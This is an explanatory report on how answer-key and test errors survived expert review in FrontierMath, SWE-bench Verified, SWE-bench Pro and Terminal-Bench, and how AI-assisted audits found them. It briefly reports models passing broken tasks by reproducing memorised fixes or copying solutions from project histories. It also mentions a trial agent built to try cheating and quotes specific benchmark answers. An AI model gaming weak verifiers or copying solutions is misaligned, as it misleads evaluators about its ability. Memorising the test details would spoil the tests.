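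The check is most useful for deciding which questions to send to an expert. Suppose that models agree on a different answer for 70% of the wrong keys that pass the filter, and for 10% of the sound ones. In the first example, the buyer would send about 48 of the 192 accepted questions to an expert. If the expert settled all of them correctly, the share of wrong keys would fall from 26% to about 9%, with only a quarter of the questions checked. Better models would make this check more effective, because they would agree on the right answer more often, but they would also make the filter more dangerous. Most of the remaining wrong keys would belong to questions on which the models disagree with one another. Requiring one success would remove many of those, except where the answer is easy to guess.

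## FrontierMath: errors that survived review by mathematicians

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of them secret, that Epoch AI uses to test AI models. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and other mathematicians reviewed each one. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had a few minutes per question and could skip checking the answer, which explains many of its errors. FrontierMath's errors are better evidence of what expert review can do, because its reviewers were specialists whose job included verifying the answers.

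### Authors, reviewers and the checking program

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports more than 60 contributing mathematicians at launch, including professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Every problem had to be new and unpublished. The first 300 make up Tiers 1 to 3, which run from undergraduate to research level, and Epoch AI later added 50 harder ones as Tier 4. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

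OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI can see the solutions to all but 50, and many contributors did not know that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch AI has published only 12 problems, so outsiders cannot check the rest. In these respects, FrontierMath resembles the private sets that laboratories buy more than GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam does. But OpenAI ordered it to test models, not to train them, and its error rate does not measure errors in any training set.

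A program marks the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the model can reason at length and run code, then submits a short Python function that must return its answer within 30 seconds. The answer is usually a whole number or an exact algebraic expression, and it earns one point if it matches the problem writer's answer and nothing otherwise. Writers had to make their problems "guessproof", with answers so large or complicated that a guess would succeed less than 1% of the time.

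With exact matching, no language model has to judge whether two answers agree, but grading depends entirely on the problem author's answer being correct. Making answers hard to guess may also make wrong answer keys more common, because a number with a dozen digits usually comes from a long calculation, and a sign error at any step changes the result. In a research paper, the theorem is often still true despite such an error.

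Expert reviewers checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity, assessed its difficulty and looked for shortcuts to the answer. Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed a second time and found errors in about one problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this rate with that of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, and promised more expert review and larger bounties for finding errors.

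### From 5% to 42%

By October 2025, Epoch AI was giving its original estimate of the error rate as 7%. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be safe, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025).

Three months later, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems and recorded them in the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One had a faulty marking program. When Epoch AI re-marked old answers, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem but received no credit. The other problem had an error in its statement. Epoch AI re-ran the stronger models on a corrected version, and only two of them solved it.

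On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a larger, AI-assisted audit had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June.

| Part | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
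| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Whole set | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

A third of 350 is about 117, so the final count of 147 is about 30 higher than the May notice implied, even if every flag was valid. Either the later review found errors that the first pass missed, or version 2 also fixed faults that nobody had called fatal. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", which makes the first explanation more likely. Tier 4 problems seem to have been harder to fix, since Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty ones, compared with 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers.

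Scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, led version 2 with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. A model that solved 80% of the sound problems and got no credit on the faulty ones would have scored 46% on the old set, and would score about 80% on a fully corrected set without having improved. Since wrong answer keys lower every strong model's score in much the same way, a stable ranking is poor evidence that the keys are right.

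Wrong answer keys can also make models look more limited than they are. By October 2025, models had together solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that further attempts would not raise this above 70%. It allowed 10% for errors and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach of the models of the time. But version 2 changed or removed 43% of the problems in these tiers. Models had probably solved some of these before the correction, since a solver can sometimes see past a misprint, but if they had solved none, they had already solved nearly every sound problem. Many of the problems that looked too hard may therefore have had the wrong answer on file. Epoch AI had also picked ten problems that no model had solved and let GPT-5 try each one 100 more times. GPT-5 solved none of them, but it would also have failed if the keys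 were wrong.

Epoch AI says a fatal error can occur in the problem statement, the answer key or the checking script, but it gives no count of each for version 2. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, abvx's commentary on the release, attributes a large share of the errors to lost signs, off-by-one slips and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. It also mentions a report that GPT-5.5 helped find many of the errors. The post gives no figures, so both claims are plausible but unconfirmed.

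### Two faulty sample problems

Errors in two of the published problems show what reviewers can overlook. The first sample on the original list concerns Artin's primitive root conjecture, which is about the remainders you get when you divide the powers of a whole number by different primes. For each number *x*, the problem defines a set of primes and the share of all primes that belong to it. The solver has to find what happens to that share as *x* grows.

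Both the set and the primes are infinite, so "share" needs a careful definition. For example, half of all whole numbers are even in the sense that the count of even numbers up to a limit *t*, divided by *t*, approaches one half as *t* grows. The author intended the same procedure, with *x* fixed while *t* grows. But the published formula divided the size of the entire set by the number of primes up to *x*. The result is infinite, as it would be if you divided the number of all even numbers by 100.

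The sample had been public for four months when a reader with experience of setting competition problems found the mistake in about five minutes. Counting only the members of the set up to *x* would give the formula a meaning, but it would make another part of the definition pointless, so the author can't have intended it. The reader could not work out the intended version and called the problem nonsense as stated.

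The problem's author agreed that the formula was nonsense and said the website now had a corrected one. But he thought dismissing the whole problem went too far. He had heard that models had tried approaches that gave approximately correct answers, so they seemed to have understood what he meant.

The other problem, PLD1, shows the weakness of that defence. In January 2026, Epoch AI found an error in its statement and discovered that several models had been correctly answering the misstated version. Their answer, 281718171540, was marked wrong because it did not match the key. In both problems, the key fit the question the author intended rather than the one they wrote.

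### Why reading a solution misses errors

Suppose a solution ends by counting the whole numbers from 17 to 93, and the author writes 93 − 17 = 76. The correct count is 77, because both 17 and 93 are included. A reviewer who follows the argument could miss the error, since the subtraction is correct and counting is the right last step. Someone who does the count without having seen the 76 has a good chance of getting 77, and the disagreement will make both people check again.

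A reviewer who reads the solution first also knows where the argument is heading, so a step that leads there looks right. Similarly, a specialist who knows how mathematicians define density may read the correct definition into a misprinted formula in a problem's statement.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence for this in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. They revised Omni-MATH, a public set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems collected from contest pages and an online forum. A mathematician with doctoral-level training read every problem statement twice, checking that it asked a question and supplied everything a solver needed. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%). They also tagged 247 (5.6%), mostly because the problems asked for a proof or an estimate or came with a picture, which made them unsuitable for automatic marking.

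Two mathematicians then examined 100 of GPT-5's answers on which two automatic judges had disagreed. In 14 cases, the problem was at fault. Eleven had wrong or incomplete answer keys, which the earlier reading had not been meant to check. The other three had ambiguous statements, which became clear only when someone tried to solve the problems, even though two readings had been meant to catch such ambiguity. Three cases are not many, but reading is probably even less reliable for FrontierMath, whose problems are harder to follow.

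A reviewer can confirm every answer in a key without noticing that others are missing. One problem with an incomplete key asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key listed (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), which all work, but (9, 2) works too, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general equation that covers every pair, and a judge instructed to trust the key marked it wrong.

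FrontierMath's 42% is almost three times Omni-MATH's 14.6%, but the figures measure different things. Ballon and colleagues' edits included formatting repairs but did not correct wrong answer keys, while Epoch AI counted errors it considered critical, wherever they occurred. Omni-MATH's problems also came mostly from competitions, where many contestants had already tried them, whereas few people other than the author had tried to solve a FrontierMath problem before models did.

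GPQA's remedy was to pay other experts to solve each question, but this is much harder with research mathematics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said that the problems he looked at were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about 40 strong undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams, had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The organisers chose problems to suit the participants, but no team had experts in all four specialist fields. Each team solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, and about 35% were solved by at least one team.

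An average team solved about four problems in roughly 22 hours of combined work, or about five hours per problem. At GPQA's rate of around $100 an hour, an independent solve would cost about $500, compared with about $25 for a GPQA question. These were also the problems the teams found easiest. Besiroglu and colleagues do not explain how reviewers verified an answer, but at this cost most reviewers probably read the author's solution instead of solving the problem themselves.

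This would also explain the early estimate of one error in 20. If 40% of the problems are faulty and a second reviewer who reads the solution notices one fault in eight, the reviewer will flag 10 of the 80 faulty problems in a sample of 200, which is 5%. The problem set changed between 2024 and 2026, so this calculation can't give the true detection rate. But if second reviewers use the same method as the first, they count only the errors that the method can detect.

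### What AI-assisted review adds

A language model can attempt every problem in every field without seeing the answer key, as often as the auditor wants. In the MIT comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. A model can also compare a written solution with the checking code line by line, which is tedious for a professor. Epoch AI has not described its procedure in detail, so it's unclear how much of the review involved solving the problems again and how much involved reading existing solutions.

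Fresh solutions are especially useful here because the answers are guessproof. Several models might all guess "B" on a multiple-choice question, but they would almost certainly not all guess 281718171540. If their shared answer differs from the key, a mathematician has one specific question to settle, which takes far less time than a full solution.

But this kind of review works only once models can solve the problems. In November 2024, none of the six models that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of the set, so a model's disagreement with the answer key was almost no evidence of an error in the key. A laboratory that buys tasks its models solve 2–3% of the time is in a similar position. Its models are least able to find errors when the tasks are new, and by the time they can, the laboratory may already have trained on those tasks. It would have to re-check its old tasks with each new model.

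AI reviewers also raise false alarms. Epoch AI believed that "most" of the AI's flags were valid, so it expected some to be wrong, but it has not published how many its reviewers rejected. If a quarter of the roughly 117 flags were false, mathematicians would have had to dismiss about 29. To do so, they had to read the model's reasoning, with the same risk of following it too readily as when they read another person's. A reviewer who accepts a persuasive but mistaken objection replaces a correct answer key with a wrong one. It would be safer for the mathematician to work out the disputed step before seeing either answer.

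Models can also repeat an author's off-by-one error, even when the answer has many digits. Agreement with the key is even weaker evidence that the key is correct if a model supplied the correction. If GPT-5.5 did find many of the errors, it is mildly reassuring that a rival company's model led the new ranking, because keys biased towards GPT-5.5's answers would have favoured OpenAI.

As in Humanity's Last Exam, the remaining errors are probably concentrated among the problems that models fail. Judging by its scores on version 2, Claude Fable 5 missed about 37 of the 285 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 5 of the 41 in Tier 4. Paying specialists to solve those 42 from scratch would be expensive per problem but feasible, whereas solving all 350 would have been a large project.

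Epoch AI has since tried a format that needs no answer key. For a newer set of 68 conjectures, models write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The remaining risk is that a conjecture is mistranslated into Lean. Fifty translations came from an existing Google project. AI produced the other 18 under Epoch AI's direction, and Epoch AI's staff reviewed them but warned that errors may remain. A misprint like the one in the Artin problem could survive translation, and a model could then score a point by proving the wrong statement.

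## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: two audits of coding tasks

SWE-bench is a public test of how well AI models repair software. Its tasks come from the work of programmers who, unlike the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems, were not writing for an automatic grader. In 2023, researchers collected problems that people had reported on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, and paired each report with the change that fixed it. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The verifier runs the tests that the programmers added with their fix, which the model never sees, and older tests that check whether the rest of the software still works.

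The experts in this case reviewed the tasks rather than writing them. OpenAI hired developers to screen the tasks in 2024, and in 2026 it hired other engineers to audit those that had passed.

### The 2024 review

OpenAI started the review because some of its model's failures seemed to be caused by flaws in the tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Each developer had first passed a test built from 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. The developers were not necessarily experts in the software, but had time to get to know it. Three developers separately judged each task.

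OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told reviewers to study the report, the original fix and its tests, and then answer two main questions on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Score | Is the report clear enough to attempt a fix? | Would every reasonable fix pass the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, the requirements are clear | Yes |
| 1 | It has gaps, but one reading makes sense | Most would, but an unusual one might fail |
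| 2 | It is vague, and success is hard to define | Some perfectly reasonable ones might fail |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand | No, the tests are too narrow, too broad or off the subject |

Reviewers had to justify each score in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long a fix would take and could report any other serious problem.

OpenAI then took the highest of the three scores on each question and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3, so a single reviewer could remove a task. Reviewers found problems with the report in 38.3% of tasks and with the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of tasks in all, including those with other problems. It chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one.

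Rejecting a task after a single objection removes many sound tasks, as OpenAI acknowledged. Suppose each reviewer notices 60% of flawed tasks and wrongly objects to 20% of sound ones. If one objection is enough, three independent reviewers remove 94% of the flawed tasks and 49% of the sound ones. With a majority vote, they would remove 65% and 10%. Statistical models that estimate each reviewer's accuracy, such as Dawid and Skene's, are a compromise between the two rules. OpenAI could afford the strict rule because the tasks cost nothing to collect. A vendor that had paid an expert $1,000 for each task would find it much harder to discard half of the sound ones.

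The reviewers often disagreed. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) analysed the published labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers scored 0.41 on the tests and either 0.21 or 0.24 on the reports, as the paper gives both figures. The usual minimum for reliable labels is about 0.67.

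Oliva and six other researchers then tried the same method on 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, the training collection that Zhang and colleagues audited. They spent about 882 hours and never reached that minimum either. They agreed most about tests in a week dominated by a project they had already discussed in depth, and least in a week that included unfamiliar software.

Low agreement is less of a problem under OpenAI's rule when reviewers disagree because each notices different faults, since the second and third reviewers then catch many that the first missed. If they disagree because the scale is vague, the rule mostly discards tasks at random.

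Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. It relied mainly on the three reviews, and also on each project's maintainers having accepted the original fix. The second reason is weak because accepting a fix confirms that it works but doesn't show that its tests would pass a different working fix.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

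The engineers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details that the task description didn't mention. In 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for features nobody had requested. The other seven had assorted problems.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited tasks, which were chosen because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and that is a minimum because the audit didn't review the other 362. This is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6%, so a leading model at 80.9% could gain at most 2.7 points. According to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with two OpenAI researchers, SWE-bench's creators put the ceiling higher, at 87% to 95%.

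But some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. One of these required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the report did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the software in question, had added this setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task for at least some of them, presumably because the public code was in its training data.

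An audit like this one can miss narrow tests, because a model that has memorised the required name will pass them. This audit would also have missed most tests that are too weak, because the engineers looked only at tasks that models often failed, and weak tests let models pass. Rajan, who found that some R2E-Gym tasks accept wrong programs, looked for the same flaw in SWE-bench Verified. In 14 of 49 tasks, a deliberately wrong fix written by a language model passed every test. All 14 came from two of the 12 software projects, so the rate for the whole set could be quite different.

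Rajan also compared 134 public sets of model results. Among tasks the 2024 reviewers had rated equally difficult, models scored about 14 percentage points higher on the weakly tested ones. The models may have been passing with wrong fixes, though the weakly tested tasks could also be easier in ways the reviewers missed.

An independent check of how strict the tests are seems to contradict OpenAI. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review fixes written by models. The maintainers looked at 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where they would have accepted a fix that the tests rejected.

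The two results are compatible. With a sample of 27, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR's reviewers also judged specific fixes, many by older models, and reviewing a bad fix cannot reveal whether the tests would also reject a good one. The reviewers were strict too, accepting only 68% of the original human fixes when they weren't told who wrote them. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. Some rejections were for untidy code, which tests don't measure, but others were for fixes that did not solve the problem or broke something else.

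### How flawed tasks passed three reviewers

The 2024 reviewers did better than the 16.4% suggests. They discarded about 1,160 tasks. If all of those were flawed and only 82 flawed tasks survived, the reviewers caught 93% of the flawed tasks. If half of the discarded tasks were sound, they caught 88%. These are upper limits, because more than 82 flawed tasks probably survived. Even a review that catches nine in ten flawed tasks can leave one in six accepted tasks flawed if enough of the original tasks were flawed.

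Two of the tasks that passed review show what the reviewers missed. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`. The report doesn't mention the name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its work. The instructions had warned reviewers about this and listed new functions, variables and error messages as the most common problems. But the task stayed in the set, which means none of its three reviewers scored it 2 or higher.

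The other task came from sympy, a program for algebra. The original fix solved three reported problems, and its tests checked all three, but the task described only one. The fix's description listed the three reports by number, and reviewers had instructions to open the page with that description before they began.

So the evidence was available in both cases, but reviewers had to imagine a correct solution different from the one in front of them and work out whether it would pass. Olivia Watkins, one of the OpenAI researchers on the podcast, said it was much easier to find a problem when looking at a strong model's best attempt. If a fix looks right but failed because of a missing name, for example, reviewers can ask whether it was fair to require that name, instead of searching for any possible problem. Watkins believed that the 2026 engineers could see such attempts, but the 2024 instructions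 don't mention any.

Model attempts would have been less useful in 2024. GPT-4o failed two-thirds of even the cleaned-up tasks, so most of its failures were probably genuine. The same limit applied to AI-assisted checks of mathematics questions. By 2026, OpenAI could run o3 on each task 64 times, 32,000 runs in total, and have people review only the suspicious cases. Mia Glaese, the other researcher, defended the original set as a strong test for its time, but said of the three reviews that "maybe we should have done more".

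An independent solve would have revealed more than a fourth reading of the same material, which might have added little. A developer who wrote a fix without seeing the original would have run into the missing `get_annotation`. Solving the tasks would also have been practical. Reviewers judged that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. If each task in between took an hour and each of the longest took four, solving every task once would take under 500 hours, plus time to learn the software. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the review took 2,265 hours, or about 27 minutes per reviewer per task.

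### SWE-bench Pro and its human-written requirements

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, the company behind Outlier. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, with 731 of the tasks public. These tasks also came from the history of real code, but people edited them much more heavily, rewriting the problem descriptions and adding a list of requirements based on what the tests check. Where a fix involved new functions, they listed the names that the tests expected, which would have repaired the pylint task. Reviewers also dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

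Without the added requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to tests that reject valid fixes, and they warn that a real programming problem may have correct solutions that fail the original tests. But the requirements probably also help a model decide what to do.

The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's second audit to 8 July 2026. The audit examined the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, which two separate reviews then examined. OpenAI sorted the flaws mainly into overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts and low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass.

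People had written the requirements to deal with strict tests and underspecified prompts. OpenAI blames the source material, in which discussion, code and tests developed together and don't always match. A person may also describe a test wrongly when putting it into words. OpenAI does not report how many of the misleading prompts came from such mistakes.

### Engineers and AI agents on the same tasks

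In one review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests, search the project's code and study how models had failed. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the 731.

In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task after training on the aims of the test and the types of flaw. They formed a judgment from the task, the tests and the original fix before they could consult the automatic analysis or the models' transcripts. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

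An engineer who read the AI's diagnosis first might accept it too readily, as a mathematician can with a written solution, and their agreement would then partly be copying. The engineers instead started from the task alone, as the 2024 reviewers had, and could then use the attempts those reviewers had lacked. This safeguard is incomplete because the engineers could still change their minds after reading the analysis, and anyone who knew that a filter had flagged every task would expect to find a fault. OpenAI could measure these effects by recording each engineer's label before and after the analysis and by mixing in some unflagged tasks.

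The engineers' judgments overlapped with the flaw categories that the agents assigned in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement on the kind of flaw, not on whether the task was broken. The engineers more often gave a task several labels. The largest difference was over low-coverage tests, which were the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Finding a missing test requires thinking about what the requested feature should do, and a failed attempt gives no hint that a test is missing.

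The agents may also have excused some tasks because they searched the surrounding code. A prompt that looks incomplete on its own can be clear to someone who has seen how the project handles similar cases. OpenAI concluded that the agents undercounted broken tasks, but the engineers may have been too harsh, and the audit had no third check to show whose count was more accurate. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks, yet their final count of broken tasks was 249. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

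Oliva and colleagues' *SPICE* system runs the 2024 questions through a language model three times and takes the majority answer. This costs about $5 per 1,000 tasks, compared with an estimated $100,000 for human reviewers. When people checked its labels on 48 tasks, they accepted 93.5% of its judgments about reports but only 60% of those about tests, because it often marked simple but valid tests as inadequate. A vendor could reasonably use such a system to find unclear wording, but not rely on it alone to decide whether a verifier is fair.

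Models can pass broken tasks. If 249 of the 731 tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 65.9%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones, or at least 56 if the agents' count of 200 is used instead. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories, and the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for that reason. Copying can work even on a task with a clear prompt and good tests.

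### The tasks outside the audits

Neither 2026 audit gave the rest of its set the same close review.

| Audit | Whole set | Examined closely | Found flawed | Share of those examined | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, engineers | 500 | 138 | about 82 | 59.4% | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 731 | 286 | 200 | 69.9% | at least 27.4% |
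| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 87.1% | at least 34.1% |

The last column is a minimum only if the auditors were right about the tasks they judged broken. The remaining 445 tasks in SWE-bench Pro passed the automatic filter, which is some evidence that they are sound. If 5% of them are broken, the engineers' total rises from 34% to 37%, and if 20% are broken, it rises to 46%. Flaws that help models pass are the most likely to be missing from the count, because a filter based on failures is less likely to flag them.

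OpenAI could have estimated the share of broken tasks among the unflagged ones by having five engineers review each of 60 chosen at random. This would have taken 300 reviews, compared with 1,430 for the flagged tasks. If none of the 60 had been broken, the true share would probably be below 5%.

These rates describe public tests, so they apply directly to training only where developers train on the same tasks, as the open-source project SkyRL did with SWE-bench Verified, according to Oliva and colleagues. The closest thing here to a private training set is a group of 276 unreleased tasks that Scale AI made from code it bought from start-ups. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on these, compared with 22.7% on the public set. Deng and colleagues take the generally lower scores as a sign that company software is harder to work on. A higher share of broken tasks would also lower scores, but outsiders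 cannot check for this.

### OpenAI's stake in the results

OpenAI audited tests that developers use to compare its models with rivals' models, and once a test is found to be broken, failing it no longer counts against a model. OpenAI's July retraction came the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. In its February audit, however, OpenAI criticised a set it had helped to create and recommended a replacement on which its own models trailed Google's, according to Latent Space.

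A more specific concern is that the February audit covered only tasks that an OpenAI model had failed. If a rival's model failed a task because of an unfair test, but o3 happened to use the expected function name, the engineers never saw that task. Deleting the 82 flawed tasks and recalculating the scores might therefore favour models that fail in the same places as o3. An auditor with no model in the ranking could avoid this by reviewing failures from several companies' models and a random sample of tasks that those models all passed.

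## Terminal-Bench: reviewing tasks for agents before they are accepted

Terminal-Bench is a public test of how well AI agents work at a computer's command line, where users type commands instead of clicking. An agent is a model that works in steps, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Terminal-Bench's reviewers study models' attempts at a task before they accept it, whereas OpenAI's auditors studied attempts at SWE-bench Pro's tasks only after that benchmark was released.

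The first version of Terminal-Bench, in May 2025, had 80 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Version 3.0, in July 2026, started again with 74 new tasks and a stricter definition of a good task. Terminal-Bench is a test set, not training data, but Scale AI and Turing, which sell training data, wrote some of its tasks. Turing says it follows the same principles when it builds training data.

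### What an author supplies

Su Park of Turing describes the four parts of a task in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (2026). The instruction gives the agent what a competent practitioner would know at the start. The environment is a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, that recreates the starting situation, such as a broken script. Someone who knows the field provides the reference solution. The verifier checks only the final result. Task writers also explain in writing why the task is hard, what the verifier measures and how long an expert would need, and they document their professional experience.

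The *Contributing* rules for an earlier version of Terminal-Bench required people to write the description and the solution themselves, because the organisers feared that tasks written with a coding assistant would be artificially easy for similar models. The organisers refused tasks whose answer changes over time, such as finding today's headline in the New York Times. They also refused tasks without a well-defined end state, such as drawing the first two levels of a Sierpinski triangle (a pattern of nested triangles) in a text editor, which leaves open which characters to use and whether to count level zero. However, one accepted task asked for a YouTube download. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, acknowledged that YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next.

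Terminal-Bench rewards authors with credit. In the early scheme, an accepted task earned two points, and six points made someone eligible to be a co-author of the paper. For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench promised to acknowledge anyone with one accepted task and to list contributors by number of accepted tasks. Both schemes reward authors per task, like the piece rates at Outlier. A flawed task that gets past the reviewers earns as much credit as a sound one, so the quality of the set depends heavily on the review.

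### From proposal to acceptance

An author first proposes an idea, which a language model and a human reviewer assess. In a sister project for scientific work, described in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench Science*, the model compares the proposal with a rubric, and people use its evaluation to decide whether to accept it. Rejecting a bad idea at this stage wastes little of the author's time, since they haven't built anything yet.

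The finished task then goes through automatic checks of its files, a review by an AI agent, and trial runs. The trial runs use the reference solution, the strongest available models, and an agent that tries to cheat. Terminal-Bench's outline of the process also includes a reviewer and a senior reviewer, so at least two people should see each task. Version 3.0 had eight senior reviewers. According to *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0*, Scale AI's account of its contribution (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026), a task must pass the automatic checks before any person looks at it.

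Human reviewers spent an average of three hours on each task in version 2.0, according to *every benchmark is broken*, compared with about 80 minutes per task, shared among three people, in OpenAI's 2024 review of SWE-bench. Ivan Bercovich, a senior reviewer on version 3.0, reports in *Good Benchmarks* (2026) that an author and a reviewer together spent well over forty hours across several months on some later tasks. At $100 an hour, forty hours would cost $4,000, twice the top of the usual price range for a training task. A vendor could not afford that for every task it sells, and Bercovich doubts that anyone can build a leading test at high volume.

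Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, later found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, despite the three hours of review. Changes in outside software after release caused some of these defects.

Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 3.0 gives the number of tasks accepted but not the number rejected. Bercovich says only that the project turned down the first several proposals and received many good ones once authors had an accepted example to look at. The organisers had hoped for 100 tasks, with the best model solving at most 30%. They released 74, and the best model solved 34%. The shortfall suggests that reviewers did not lower their standards to reach the target, though a shortage of submissions could also explain it.

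For an earlier version, the project assigned reviewers at random. They had all written tasks and could tidy up a submission, but they often couldn't tell whether the underlying idea was sound. Bercovich now wants a reviewer who could solve the task and has also written one. A domain expert who has never built a task may miss unusual ways an agent could reach the answer, while a non-expert may mistake a poor task for a good one because of its specialised language. He recommends that one reviewer stay with a task from idea to acceptance, starting with a call of about fifty minutes.

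### What authors fail to notice

A task author knows the answer, the method and the conventions of the field, and can't easily forget them while writing. Bercovich's guideline *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (April 2026) collects the resulting mistakes.

Many authors write tasks the way they would write requests to a chatbot, with emphasis, repetition and step-by-step advice, because they are used to wanting the model to succeed. Bercovich's favourite task instead asks the agent to install Windows XP in a virtual machine, name the administrator account `tb-admin` and leave the machine at the login screen. The agent must work out for itself that it has to rebuild the installation disc so that the installer runs without asking questions, then restart without the disc. If the instruction had listed those steps, the task would have tested little more than following a list. The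 task never entered the official set, because each run took too long.

Some authors who want a hard task make the opposite mistake and delete words from a working instruction until models fail. This may meet a difficulty target, but the problem is no harder, and the agent now has to guess at the missing details.

Authors also leave out what they take for granted. *Task Fidelity Scaling Laws* (Crawford, 2026), the published version of a talk, gives an example in which the task is to write a function that returns each name in a list once. The hidden test passes only if the names are in the order in which they first appeared, so a program that returns them alphabetically does what was requested and fails. Bercovich describes a subtler case, in which the author plants typing errors in a set of invoices and writes a solution that pairs up names differing by only a few letters. The solution works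 because the author chose the errors, and other equally realistic errors could have made it fail.

Reviewers and authors often disagree about gaps in a task's instruction, with the reviewer calling the task incomplete and the author replying that everyone in the field knows the convention. Bercovich would make the author cite an authoritative source for it. He also suggests adding the disputed fact to the instruction and running the models again. If a very hard task becomes very easy, its difficulty came from the missing fact.

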